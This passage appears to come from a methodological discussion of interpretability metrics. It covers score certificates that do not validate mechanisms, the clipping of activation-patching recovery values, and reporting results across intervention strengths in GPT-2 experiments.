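However, as Asiaee states explicitly, the certificate applies to the score, not the mechanism behind it. In Liu and Chen's GPT-2 models with visible planted pathways, a certificate would correctly confirm DAS's high success rate on pronouns, even though nearly all of those successes used the wrong route.

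Keeping scores between 0 and 1 can also hide a possible sign of an unnatural intervention. For activation patching, Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so a patch with an inflated effect, like those Tanyel and Ayvaz found, could get the same score as a whole-state patch. Asiaee considers such clipping often acceptable because extreme values may come from unnatural interventions. When the claim is about a natural mechanism, that possibility is a reason to report the unclipped values too.

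Asiaee recommends reporting results for several versions of Π, from weak interventions to strong ones. A researcher studying two components could report results for whole-state patches at one site separately from those for joint patches. If an explanation predicts the first set well and the second badly, either it has missed how the components interact or the joint patches have pushed the network into behaviour it doesn't normally show.
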